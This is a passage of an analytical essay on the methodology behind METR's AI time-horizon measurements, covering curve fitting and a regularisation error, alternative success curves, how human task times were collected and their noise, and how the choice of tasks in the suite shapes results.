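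ErnestScribbler accounted for human failures more cautiously, by counting failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take. This raised the 50% horizons by 28% to 47% but had little effect on the doubling time. The failures therefore suggest that METR's horizons are too short by its own baseliners' standard, but they don't by themselves justify a growth rate three times faster. The argument against fixed thresholds is sound for anyone asking when AI will match people, but answering that question requires human success rates that METR has not yet measured well.

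### Matching the threshold to the question

A 50% threshold is the best choice for measuring the speed of progress. METR's data determine that part of the curve best, broken tasks affect it least, and typical and marginal success coincide there.

For someone deciding whether to delegate work, the right threshold depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose an AI attempt takes almost no time or money, and checking it takes a fifth of the time the work would take by hand. If the AI's success rate is p, a person who checks every result and redoes the failures spends 0.2 + (1 − p) of the original time. That is 70% of the original time at a 50% success rate and 40% at an 80% success rate. In this example, delegating already saves time on tasks at the 50% horizon, and the savings become large for tasks at the 80% horizon.

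If nobody can check the result, the threshold depends on the cost of an undetected error. When an error costs L times the labour saved, delegation is worthwhile only if the success rate p is above 1 − 1/L. An error that costs 50 times the labour saved therefore requires 98% success. At that level, the logistic curve and the constant-hazard model give time horizons that differ by a factor of almost three, so extrapolating from a 50% horizon is of little use for such work. A company that wants to automate one kind of task would do better to test the AI on a few hundred varied examples of it.

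## The curve fitted to successes and failures

METR's logistic curve uses only two adjustable numbers, h and β, to describe a model's results on tasks that take anywhere from seconds to a day. Results at one end of the suite therefore affect estimates at the other.

### How METR fits the curve

METR finds each model's h and β by maximizing a weighted log-likelihood, which measures how probable the curve makes the observed results, summed over all tasks:

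Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the model's success rate across its runs on a task, p is the chance of success that the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight, which is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16 similar tasks, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry found that removing the weights changed time horizons by less than 10%.

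METR calculates each horizon's confidence interval with the same bootstrap it uses for the doubling time, resampling task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. The interval often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it was much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, so a sample that omits several of the model's failures can produce a horizon far longer than the longest task. Every refit uses a logistic curve, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the curve's shape.

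### Why failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

The log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve predicts a 60% chance of success and the run fails, the log-likelihood falls by 0.9. If the curve predicts 99.9%, the same failure lowers it by 6.9. A logistic curve steep enough to match a strong model's results on long tasks predicts almost certain success on very short ones, yet AI models occasionally fail those. Because these failures are penalized so heavily, the fitted curve has a smaller β, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and flattens the whole curve.

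A hypothetical Model C shows the effect on the horizon. The suite has only one-minute and eight-hour tasks, and Model C passes 60% of its runs on the eight-hour tasks. A two-parameter curve can match two success rates exactly, so the horizons can be calculated directly from the formula.

| Success on one-minute tasks | β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.56 | 1.4 hours | 16 hours |
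| 99.9% | 1.05 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |

Model C does better on one-minute tasks and equally well on eight-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon is shorter. Its better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper. Its 50% horizon lies beyond the longest task, and a steeper curve falls from 60% to 50% over a smaller increase in task length.

Barry found the same effect in real data by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed record is strictly better than the real one, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Dropping the tasks that take people only seconds changed horizons by less than 10%, so most of the effect probably comes from failures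 on tasks of a minute or more.

A measure of capability should not fall when a model does better, as this one can. The defect hardly matters for models well inside the suite's range, because the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than their 50% point. But METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nothing firmly constrains the long-task end of a very strong model's curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

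The logistic curve can also fit badly near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post by the pseudonymous shash42, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks. But its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours. A logistic curve can't follow such a sudden drop, so the fitted curve underestimated success on the shorter tasks. However, the 60% estimate had a margin of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could have been below half.

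### The regularisation mistake

The penalty that flattened METR's curves until March 3, 2026 was a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to keep a model from fitting noise. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood alone, the code maximized

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. A steeper curve has a larger β and so a larger penalty, and the fit settled on a β that was too small. METR corrected this by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes its effect negligible.

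The penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered weak models' because it applied only to the slope, β. It flattened the fitted curve, which still had to match the model's average success rate over the weighted suite, so the curve pivoted. A strong model's average is well above 50%, so the pivot lies at task lengths shorter than the 50% horizon. Beyond the pivot, the flattened curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the pivot lies at lengths longer than the horizon, so flattening moves the 50% point toward shorter tasks.

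METR originally published a 50% horizon of 14 hours and 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, and the corrected figure was 11 hours and 59 minutes. This 17% drop is close to the 20% maximum that Barry reports for recent models. The correction generally raised the 80% horizons, because the penalty had lowered them for all models.

### Barry's alternative curves

The mistake led Barry to check whether other, equally reasonable ways of fitting the curve would change the results. Some keep the logistic shape but make it less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One gives every AI the same slope, so that a few odd failures cannot flatten one model's curve. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a half-percent risk of failure. A third gives all attempts at the same task a shared chance of success that can differ from the curve's prediction, so several failures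 on one peculiar task count for less than the same number of failures on different tasks.

Barry also replaced the log-likelihood with squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates. With the log-likelihood, the penalty for a failure is 7.5 times as large when the predicted success rate was 99.9% as when it was 60%. With squared error, it is less than three times as large.

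Other alternatives change the curve's shape. The Cauchy curve approaches certainty so slowly that going from 90% to 99% success requires a task ten times as far from the horizon on a logarithmic scale, compared with about twice as far on a logistic curve. The Weibull curve generalizes Ord's constant-hazard model by letting the risk of failure per minute rise or fall with task length. Barry also tried methods that assume no particular formula, including a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

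For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The table gives approximate results for Opus 4.6, worked back from Barry's published figures, which adjust for noise in human times.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, at most 99.5% success | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min |
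| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

Allowing a half-percent failure rate barely changes the 50% horizon, but sharing the slope shortens it by almost a third. All these estimates are well inside the bootstrap interval, and Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The shared slope also predicted best in Barry's cross-validation, which leaves out one task family at a time. Barry had first tried pulling each model's slope partway toward the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, up to the limit where all models share a single slope. Most of the other logistic fits, the Weibull curve and one of the methods without a formula did similarly well, so the data provide little evidence about which shape is right.

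The argument for keeping separate slopes is that a shared slope would hide part of newer models' progress if their curves really are flatter, with success falling off more slowly on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion of Claude Opus 4.5, points to a noisy trend in that direction. But failures on easy tasks also flatten the curves, especially those of the strongest models, so the trend could be an artefact. The cross-validation results favour the shared slope, at least until METR has enough long tasks to measure each model's slope well.

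The shape of the curve has much less effect on the growth rate. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026), a personal project, compared the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. The doubling time of the 50% horizon was 121 days with the logistic curve and 130 days with isotonic regression. For the 80% horizon, the doubling times were 121 and 111 days. Because isotonic regression doesn't tie the two horizons together through a formula, its results are better evidence than METR's own that the 50% and 80% trends are similar. The Bayesian model in Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Of the two isotonic estimates, the 50% figure (about 4.3 months) is inside that interval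 and the 80% figure (about 3.6 months) is just below it.

### A shared conversion from human time to difficulty

All the logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in 79 families. They took the logistic curve with a shared slope as their baseline:

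log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the AI's ability. Raising α by one unit multiplies the AI's odds of success on every task by about 2.7. The horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ h = α/β.

Nguyen and Fithian's first alternative replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces that can bend but never turn downward. Barry had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each AI, and they did not beat the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single spline for all 26 AIs, which gives them far more data to estimate its shape.

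Their second alternative is a full item-response model. A task's difficulty is the value that f predicts from its human time, plus an adjustment for its family and another for the task itself, so two 20-minute tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The model also accounts for repeated runs on the same task being similar, so many runs by one AI on one task add little weight. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success rate over the range of difficulties at each task length.

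Nguyen and Fithian evaluated the models with 12 metrics, combining four scores with three weightings. Two of the scores measure the accuracy of the predicted success rates, one with log-likelihood and the other with squared error. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons. For the 50% horizon, failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones count equally as errors. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one. The three weightings are equal weight for every task, equal weight for every task family, and METR's square-root compromise. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four.

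Both alternatives had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 metrics, but for most individual AIs the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Much of the average improvement came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new horizon was outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. The new success curves for the strongest AIs were nearly the same as the baseline's, so the reanalysis changes the middle of METR's plot much more than its recent end.

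### Predictiveness and comparability

f is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises, so a slight gain in ability in that range moves the 50% point a long way.

Predictiveness is how well human time predicts whether an AI will succeed. Suppose an older AI has a 50% horizon of three minutes and a newer one has a horizon of 30 minutes. If the newer AI passes 55% of three-minute tasks and the older one passes 45% of 30-minute tasks, their success rates differ by only five percentage points at either length, and the tenfold difference in horizon greatly exaggerates the improvement. These percentages are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in METR's data. At every task length they plotted, success rates differed much less between an AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon than they did across the plot's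 other jumps in horizon. Human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, and the weakness is confined to this region.

Comparability requires that equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal gains in capability. It fails on METR's suite because f is much flatter in one region than elsewhere. Gregory Lewis makes a broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that claims about the size of AI progress need a scale on which one unit always represents the same improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, and that no existing measure of AI capability provides one. Each unit of Nguyen and Fithian's ability score multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but the units may not be equally useful or equally dangerous, so the score does not answer Lewis's objection.

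### Why the ability scores reproduce METR's plot

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores from their item-response model in place of time horizons. Ability has no natural unit, so they shifted and stretched the scores, using two constants chosen to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996). This match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and the new model's own horizons.

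The formulas explain why this can happen. In the baseline, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β, which is ability on a different scale. In the item-response model, the horizon is the human time at which f equals α/β, so a bend in f bends the plot of horizons but not the plot of abilities. An AI's ability estimate depends on its results on every task, from seconds to 30 hours, and the flat region covers a limited part of that range. Assuming a straight line therefore barely changes the ability estimates, although it gives the wrong conversion into minutes for AIs in the flat region. If f had been less straight, the two plots would not have matched.

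METR's plot is thus a good record of how ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that someone who believes f is bent should call the plotted quantity ability instead of a time horizon. They say they do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's plot. They also assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time has a consistent meaning and METR measures it well, so their results neither support nor refute criticisms of those assumptions.

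A forecast is reliable only if the conversion from ability into human time also holds for tasks longer than any in the suite. Going from a 30-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 2.5 doublings, or about 11 months at METR's January 2026 doubling time of 131 days. If ability keeps growing at the same rate but difficulty rises only half as steeply with task length beyond 30 hours, the same increase takes about five months. If difficulty rises twice as steeply, it takes about 21 months. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks would follow the same roughly straight line between task length and difficulty.

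## How long the tasks take people

METR's success curve and most of the alternatives to it treat each task's human time as an exact number. But people differ greatly in how fast they do the same job, so the number depends on whose time METR records. People can differ in skill, as an expert in that kind of problem and a typical professional do. They can also differ in context, as a newcomer to the project and someone who already knows its codebase (its program code) do. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description leaves out.

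METR's times come from people with high skill but little context. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times. But the baseliners also know much less about the work than an employee would, which lengthens them. On its measurements page, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. METR also calls the figures "human expert" times there, but acknowledges that they probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

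### How METR collects the times

METR times outside contractors, called baseliners, on most of the tasks that take longer than a minute. They work in the same software environment as the AI, and METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. *Against the METR graph* (2026), a critical essay by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR documentation saying that the pay was $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. A baseliner who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest one also got the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that took three hours on average, the bonuses would be $120 for success and $240 for speed.

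People made more than 800 attempts at tasks in the original suite, totalling 2,529 hours. On the tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR calculated task lengths only from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a typical task in TH1.1 had about four attempts.

METR's method for estimating how long a task takes people depends on the task's length. For tasks of under a minute, METR staff timed themselves with a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions, because the usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds. METR counts each task from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, as eight hours. People had eight hours to score as high as they could on these tasks, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. These participants were allowed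 to use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

For some tasks without a valid baseline, METR uses the time someone took to check that the task works (a quality-assurance test) instead of an expert's estimate. The share of tasks without valid baselines rose from 12% in the original study (21 of 169) to 29% in TH1.1, so the larger suite depends more on judgement.

A change of method at a particular task length can distort the measured growth rate, because it affects short and long tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose this overhead is five minutes on every contractor-timed task. A task recorded at ten minutes then contains five minutes of work, and one recorded at four hours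 contains three hours and 55 minutes. METR's recorded times would then be 4.6 doublings apart, but the times spent on the work itself would be 5.6 doublings apart. Over that range, a measured doubling time of four months would correspond to an actual doubling time of about 3.3 months.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same work

Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of context on five issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of METR's own code repositories. They split one issue in two, making six tasks. The repository's maintainers, the staff who look after its code, had fixed these issues as part of their normal work. Contractors and three AI models then attempted some of them. Maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant the work could be merged after trivial fixes. Four tasks have times for both maintainers and contractors.

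| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder in a data pipeline | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 0.88 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 0.85 |
| Write comments in ten program files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0 |
| Change the weighting in a resampling procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0 |

The last ratio is probably too low, because the contractor's solution scored only 0.25. The contractor who attempted the split issue also worked on a slightly different version of it.

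The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and β = 1, the success curve predicts an average success rate of 83% on these four tasks using the maintainers' times and 31% using the contractors' times. o1's actual average score was 43%. Like the contractors, an AI model starts without knowledge of the codebase, so a newcomer's time is a reasonable measure of how difficult a task is for it. However, the contractors often didn't know the repository's tools, whereas the models knew them but struggled with the larger context of the code.

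An employer who wants to know how much of a maintainer's work an AI can replace has to convert the horizon into maintainers' time, and four tasks are too few to establish how. The employer could divide by a ratio of between five and 18, the range that Kwa and colleagues report. A 12-hour horizon would then correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. But the extra time the contractors needed varied much less than the ratios did, from 64 to 93 minutes across the four tasks. If getting to know the codebase takes about 80 minutes whatever the task, the employer would subtract that time instead, and the same 12-hour horizon would correspond to more than ten and a half hours.

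Context also seems to matter most on short tasks in METR's small sample of SWE-bench Verified timings, where contractors were far slower than the assigned lengths only on the shortest fixes. In both samples, contractors' times are less spread out than those of people who know the code, so horizons measured in insiders' time would grow faster than METR's. This is tentative, because the only repository task that took a maintainer a long time (nearly four hours) has no contractor time. The gap should also be smaller on METR's own suite, whose tasks are designed to need little context, although baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

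### Averages, failed attempts and caps

METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times because a few very slow attempts would dominate the arithmetic mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better. METR's January 2026 note on limitations estimates that the arithmetic mean would make task lengths about 25% longer. The difference depends on how much baseliners' times vary and how many baseliners succeed, and the two means are equal when only one succeeds. Since long tasks tend to have fewer successes, the arithmetic mean would lengthen them slightly less than short and medium tasks. Even if it added 25% to one-minute tasks and nothing to eight-hour tasks, it would shrink the range between them, which is almost nine doublings, by only a third of a doubling.

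Dropping failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter. If someone gives up after two hours, the task would have taken that person more than two hours, and survival analysis can use this information. Model A's middle task had successes at 40 and 90 minutes and a failure after two hours. Treating the failure as a success at two hours raises the task's length from 60 minutes to 76, and the true figure would be higher.

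Kwa and colleagues ignored failures partly because many had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom or interruptions, and partly because they would need many more baselines to estimate how people's success rate changes with the time they spend. The pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. We can learn little about a task's length from an attempt that someone abandoned after ten minutes for that reason.

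In a reanalysis dated November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, more than using the arithmetic mean would, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Dropping failures therefore probably hides little of the growth, contrary to what Kwa and colleagues suspected.

A third adjustment caps every task length at eight hours. Barry applied it in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions because several tasks clearly take people at least that long, but the higher figures may be exaggerated. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, while older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours even though no capped task was longer than that, which Barry takes as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks are not driving the results. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight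 hours, such as a task that METR records at six hours but that really takes two.

### Noise in the recorded times

Barry also estimated how far a single timing is likely to be from a task's true length, meaning the typical time for METR's pool of baseliners. Using the tasks with several successful baselines, Barry found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, so a one-hour task would usually take a baseliner between 20 minutes and three hours. Averaging reduces the error. Under Barry's model, the geometric mean of three successful baselines has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length.

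Barry measured the error in estimates using tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before anyone completed a baseline. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates METR has to rely on could be worse, because they are for tasks that no baseliner attempted or completed, which may be harder to judge.

Errors in estimated task lengths can bias results on the longest tasks in the suite, even if the errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 40 tasks take four hours and ten take 16, and METR estimates all the lengths. A tenth of the estimates are four times too long and another tenth are four times too short. METR then records 12 tasks at 16 hours, but four of those take only four hours. A model that passes these four appears to be better at 16-hour tasks than it is. The opposite error has less effect, because only one 16-hour task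 is recorded at four hours, alongside 32 correctly timed tasks.

Barry could not remove the noise from the data, so the adjustment works by adding more and observing the effect. The technique is called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors, with larger errors for estimated tasks than for baselined ones, and refitted the success curves. This produced 200 altered data sets for each level of added noise. The next step was to fit a formula for the average effect:

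h(λ) = h(0) · e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise relative to the amount already in the data, h(0) is the horizon with no added noise, and b is a constant estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 represents removing the existing noise and gives a corrected horizon of h(0) · e^(−b). For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowers the horizon from 11 hours and 59 minutes to seven hours and 38 minutes, so b is about 0.45. Adding as much noise again (λ = 1) would raise the horizon to almost 19 hours on average.

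The simulations varied widely around that average. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to a 150% increase. Reversing a 150% increase takes a 60% reduction, which matches the upper limit of METR's range for the correction. The extrapolation to less noise also relies on a pattern that Barry could observe only when adding noise. Like the timing test in the original paper, SIMEX covers only independent errors.

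ErnestScribbler calculated how uncertainty in human times affects the horizons and doubling times, accounting for the small number of attempts per task, failures, and tasks that no one completed. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. An error shared by all tasks has a much larger effect. If it is as large as the typical difference between baseliners, it moves the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Barry's noise model gives a similar estimate of that difference, a factor of about 2.2.

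ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether stronger baseliners got the harder tasks. If the baseliners on one-hour tasks were typical of the pool but those on eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast, the eight-hour tasks would take a typical baseliner 16 hours. The two groups of tasks would then be four doublings apart instead of three, so a measured doubling time of four months over that range would really be three months.

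### Timing the longest tasks

Most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so measured times are scarcest at the task lengths where the newest models' horizons fall. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, but the longest tasks run to 30 hours, so the standard procedure is unlikely to have produced the longest recorded times. TH1.1 also includes five RE-Bench tasks, whose eight-hour length was set by rule rather than measured.

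Timing people costs more as tasks get longer. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. At a success rate of one half, three successful baselines of a single 167-hour task would take about six attempts, or 1,000 hours of work if each attempt ran to full length. That is two-fifths of the hours spent on all baselines for the original suite, and at $50 to $100 an hour it would cost $50,000 to $100,000 before bonuses.

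METR's newest suite, TH2, adds longer tasks and appears to rely at least partly on estimates of how long they take people. Kinniment and colleagues cover this subject in the appendix "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

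If the errors in such estimates are independent, averaging over many tasks reduces their effect. With 20 long tasks and errors as large as those Barry found, the geometric mean of the estimated lengths would usually be within about 35% of the true value. But the same few researchers may judge many of the tasks, and if they all tend to guess twice the real length, adding tasks won't correct the error. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, such an error would make models that reach those tasks appear 3.6 months further along the trend than they are.

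### Witkin's critique of the baselines

Witkin, writing in *Transformer*, considers the human times so flawed that the METR graph "cannot be saved". METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original study had about three successful baselines per task, and the same person often provided times for several tasks. Witkin argues that such a small and unrepresentative group can't show how long tasks take "humans". This is a fair criticism of METR's public summaries, which describe task lengths as the time humans take. It matters less for comparisons between models, because METR scores every model against the same recorded times.

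Witkin also objects that hourly pay rewards slow work. METR offered bonuses to prevent this, but only the fastest baseliner received the one for speed. In the example with an $80 hourly rate, working an extra hour pays better unless it lowers the chance of a $240 bonus by more than 33 percentage points. This holds only if the baseliner has no other work to do. If METR has another task waiting, an hour spent on it also earns $80 and brings a chance of further bonuses, so finishing quickly pays better. Kwa and colleagues mention that contractors gave up early to move on to other tasks, which suggests that other work was often available.

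The comparison with maintainers is Witkin's main evidence that METR's times, and therefore its horizons, are too long. METR agrees about the direction of the error. In its January note, published before the essay appeared in *Transformer*, it acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners and argues that using the same conventions throughout matters most. But the five- to 18-fold difference comes from repository work that depends heavily on context, so it is a poor guide to the size of the error on self-contained tasks.

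METR did not comment on the essay to *Transformer*, but readers replied to it. One argued that the exact values on the vertical axis hardly matter if growth is exponential. Another asked Witkin to turn the criticisms into predictions that METR or another group could test, such as how much faster a different sample of people with different incentives would be. Responding to the point that other benchmarks show similar trends, Witkin wrote in a comment on *Transformer* that annotators had guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks and that AI companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. The agreement could therefore come from shared errors.

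Witkin also argued that METR's confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in human times, and that including it would make the intervals enormous, if anyone could calculate it at all from such a sample. Witkin is right that the intervals ignore this uncertainty. ErnestScribbler later found that including it widens the horizons' intervals by 14%, which suggests that the random part is modest. That result does not cover the possibility that METR's recruits differ systematically from other professionals, which was the more serious part of Witkin's objection.

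Witkin argues that the errors differ between short and long tasks, which would affect the measured growth rate. Specialists might save little time on a short task but finish a long one much faster than METR's baseliners, many of whom worked outside their speciality. The recorded times would then be too spread out, and true growth would be slower than measured. The repository and SWE-bench timings suggest the opposite, since insiders saved proportionally more time on the shorter tasks. But those timings reflect familiarity with a codebase, and specialist knowledge could have a different effect.

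The further back a trend goes, the larger the error in task lengths must be to change its doubling time substantially. Suppose one-minute tasks have the right length and the error grows steadily from there. For the true doubling time to be twice the measured one, specialists would have to finish METR's eight-hour tasks in 22 minutes, which is hard to believe. If the trend instead starts with models at a one-hour horizon, and one-hour tasks are timed correctly, specialists would have to finish the eight-hour tasks in two hours and 50 minutes. The measured time would then be too long by a factor of less than three, and Barry found that individual baseliners often differ by that much. Timing specialists on a sample of METR's long tasks would show whether the recent trend has an error of this size.

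## The tasks in the suite

Even if the timings were perfect, a time horizon would depend on which tasks METR chose. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon describes its results on work resembling the 228 tasks in TH1.1. Nobody has listed the work those tasks represent.

### A sample from an unlisted population

Nguyen and Fithian build this dependence into their definition of the horizon, which uses success rates averaged over a population of tasks. They imagine METR drawing its suite at random from that population. In practice, METR wrote or selected its tasks by hand, so the population can only be described as the tasks the suite happens to resemble.

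A model's horizon depends on the mix of tasks at each length but not, in principle, on their number, because the curve averages within each length. Suppose a hypothetical Model D passes 10% of two-hour security contests and 80% of two-hour machine-learning tasks. If the suite has equal numbers of each, Model D passes 45% of its two-hour tasks and, with a β of 1, has a horizon of one hour and 38 minutes. If only a quarter of the two-hour tasks are security contests, it passes 62.5%, and its horizon is three hours and 20 minutes, about twice as long.

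METR's confidence intervals don't include this kind of uncertainty, because the bootstrap resamples only the existing suite. The share of security contests varies between draws, but it centers on the share METR chose. None of the 10,000 draws can include a kind of work that the suite lacks. The interval estimates how much a horizon would vary if METR built another suite in the same way. A group that built a suite from different kinds of work could get a result far outside it.

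*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in the companies' own work. Naam estimated that on September 1, 2026, the METR-style 80% horizon of the best models was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

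The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's index, and METR did not measure it. If the companies count the time their own staff would need, some of the gap comes from the staff's familiarity with the work. But a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, far more than any choice of curve or averaging method could explain. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

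### Where the tasks come from

METR's original suite, TH1, combines three collections. The shortest tasks are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which METR wrote for the study. Each is a single step in a developer's work. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is much more varied. One of its tasks, which takes people nine minutes, is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. RE-Bench consists of eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

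| Collection | Tasks in TH1 | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours |

Every frontier model since GPT-4 has had a horizon longer than a minute, so HCAST largely determines the recent trend. The time humans take to complete its tasks spans almost 11 doublings, with an average of about nine tasks per doubling.

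The SWAA tasks matter mainly for the early models. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 objected that the straight-line relation between average success rate and the logarithm of task length, measured in human time, seemed to hold only for these very short tasks. A reader checked this by rerunning METR's code without them. Each doubling of task length lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, close to the 7.2 for the full suite, but task length explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%. Task length therefore predicts difficulty less well among the longer tasks. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that without the SWAA tasks, horizons from 2023 to 2025 grew at a rate within 11% of the long-run rate.

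The weights given to task families also determine which population of tasks the results describe. Nguyen and Fithian explain that giving every task equal weight estimates performance on a randomly chosen task, while giving every family equal weight estimates performance on a task from a randomly chosen family. METR's square-root weights are a compromise that doesn't correspond to any simple way of choosing a task, though they have little effect on the horizons.

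### How few tasks can decide a result

During 2025, the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour to almost five. Shash42 counted only 14 tasks in METR's data that took one to four hours. Six of them took more than two hours, and most of these were capture-the-flag security contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six. Shash42 suspected that its developer, Anthropic, had avoided training it on security work because of the potential for misuse.

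As a simple approximation, if tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and a model passes everything below its horizon, each additional success moves the horizon past one more task. With fourteen tasks over two doublings, or seven per doubling, one more success raises the horizon by about 10%, which equals 19 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A developer who trained a model to pass all six of the tasks between two and four hours would double the model's horizon, even if the model improved at nothing else. shash42 argued that because METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, a developer could produce training data on the same topics, either deliberately or while pursuing the same skills for commercial reasons.

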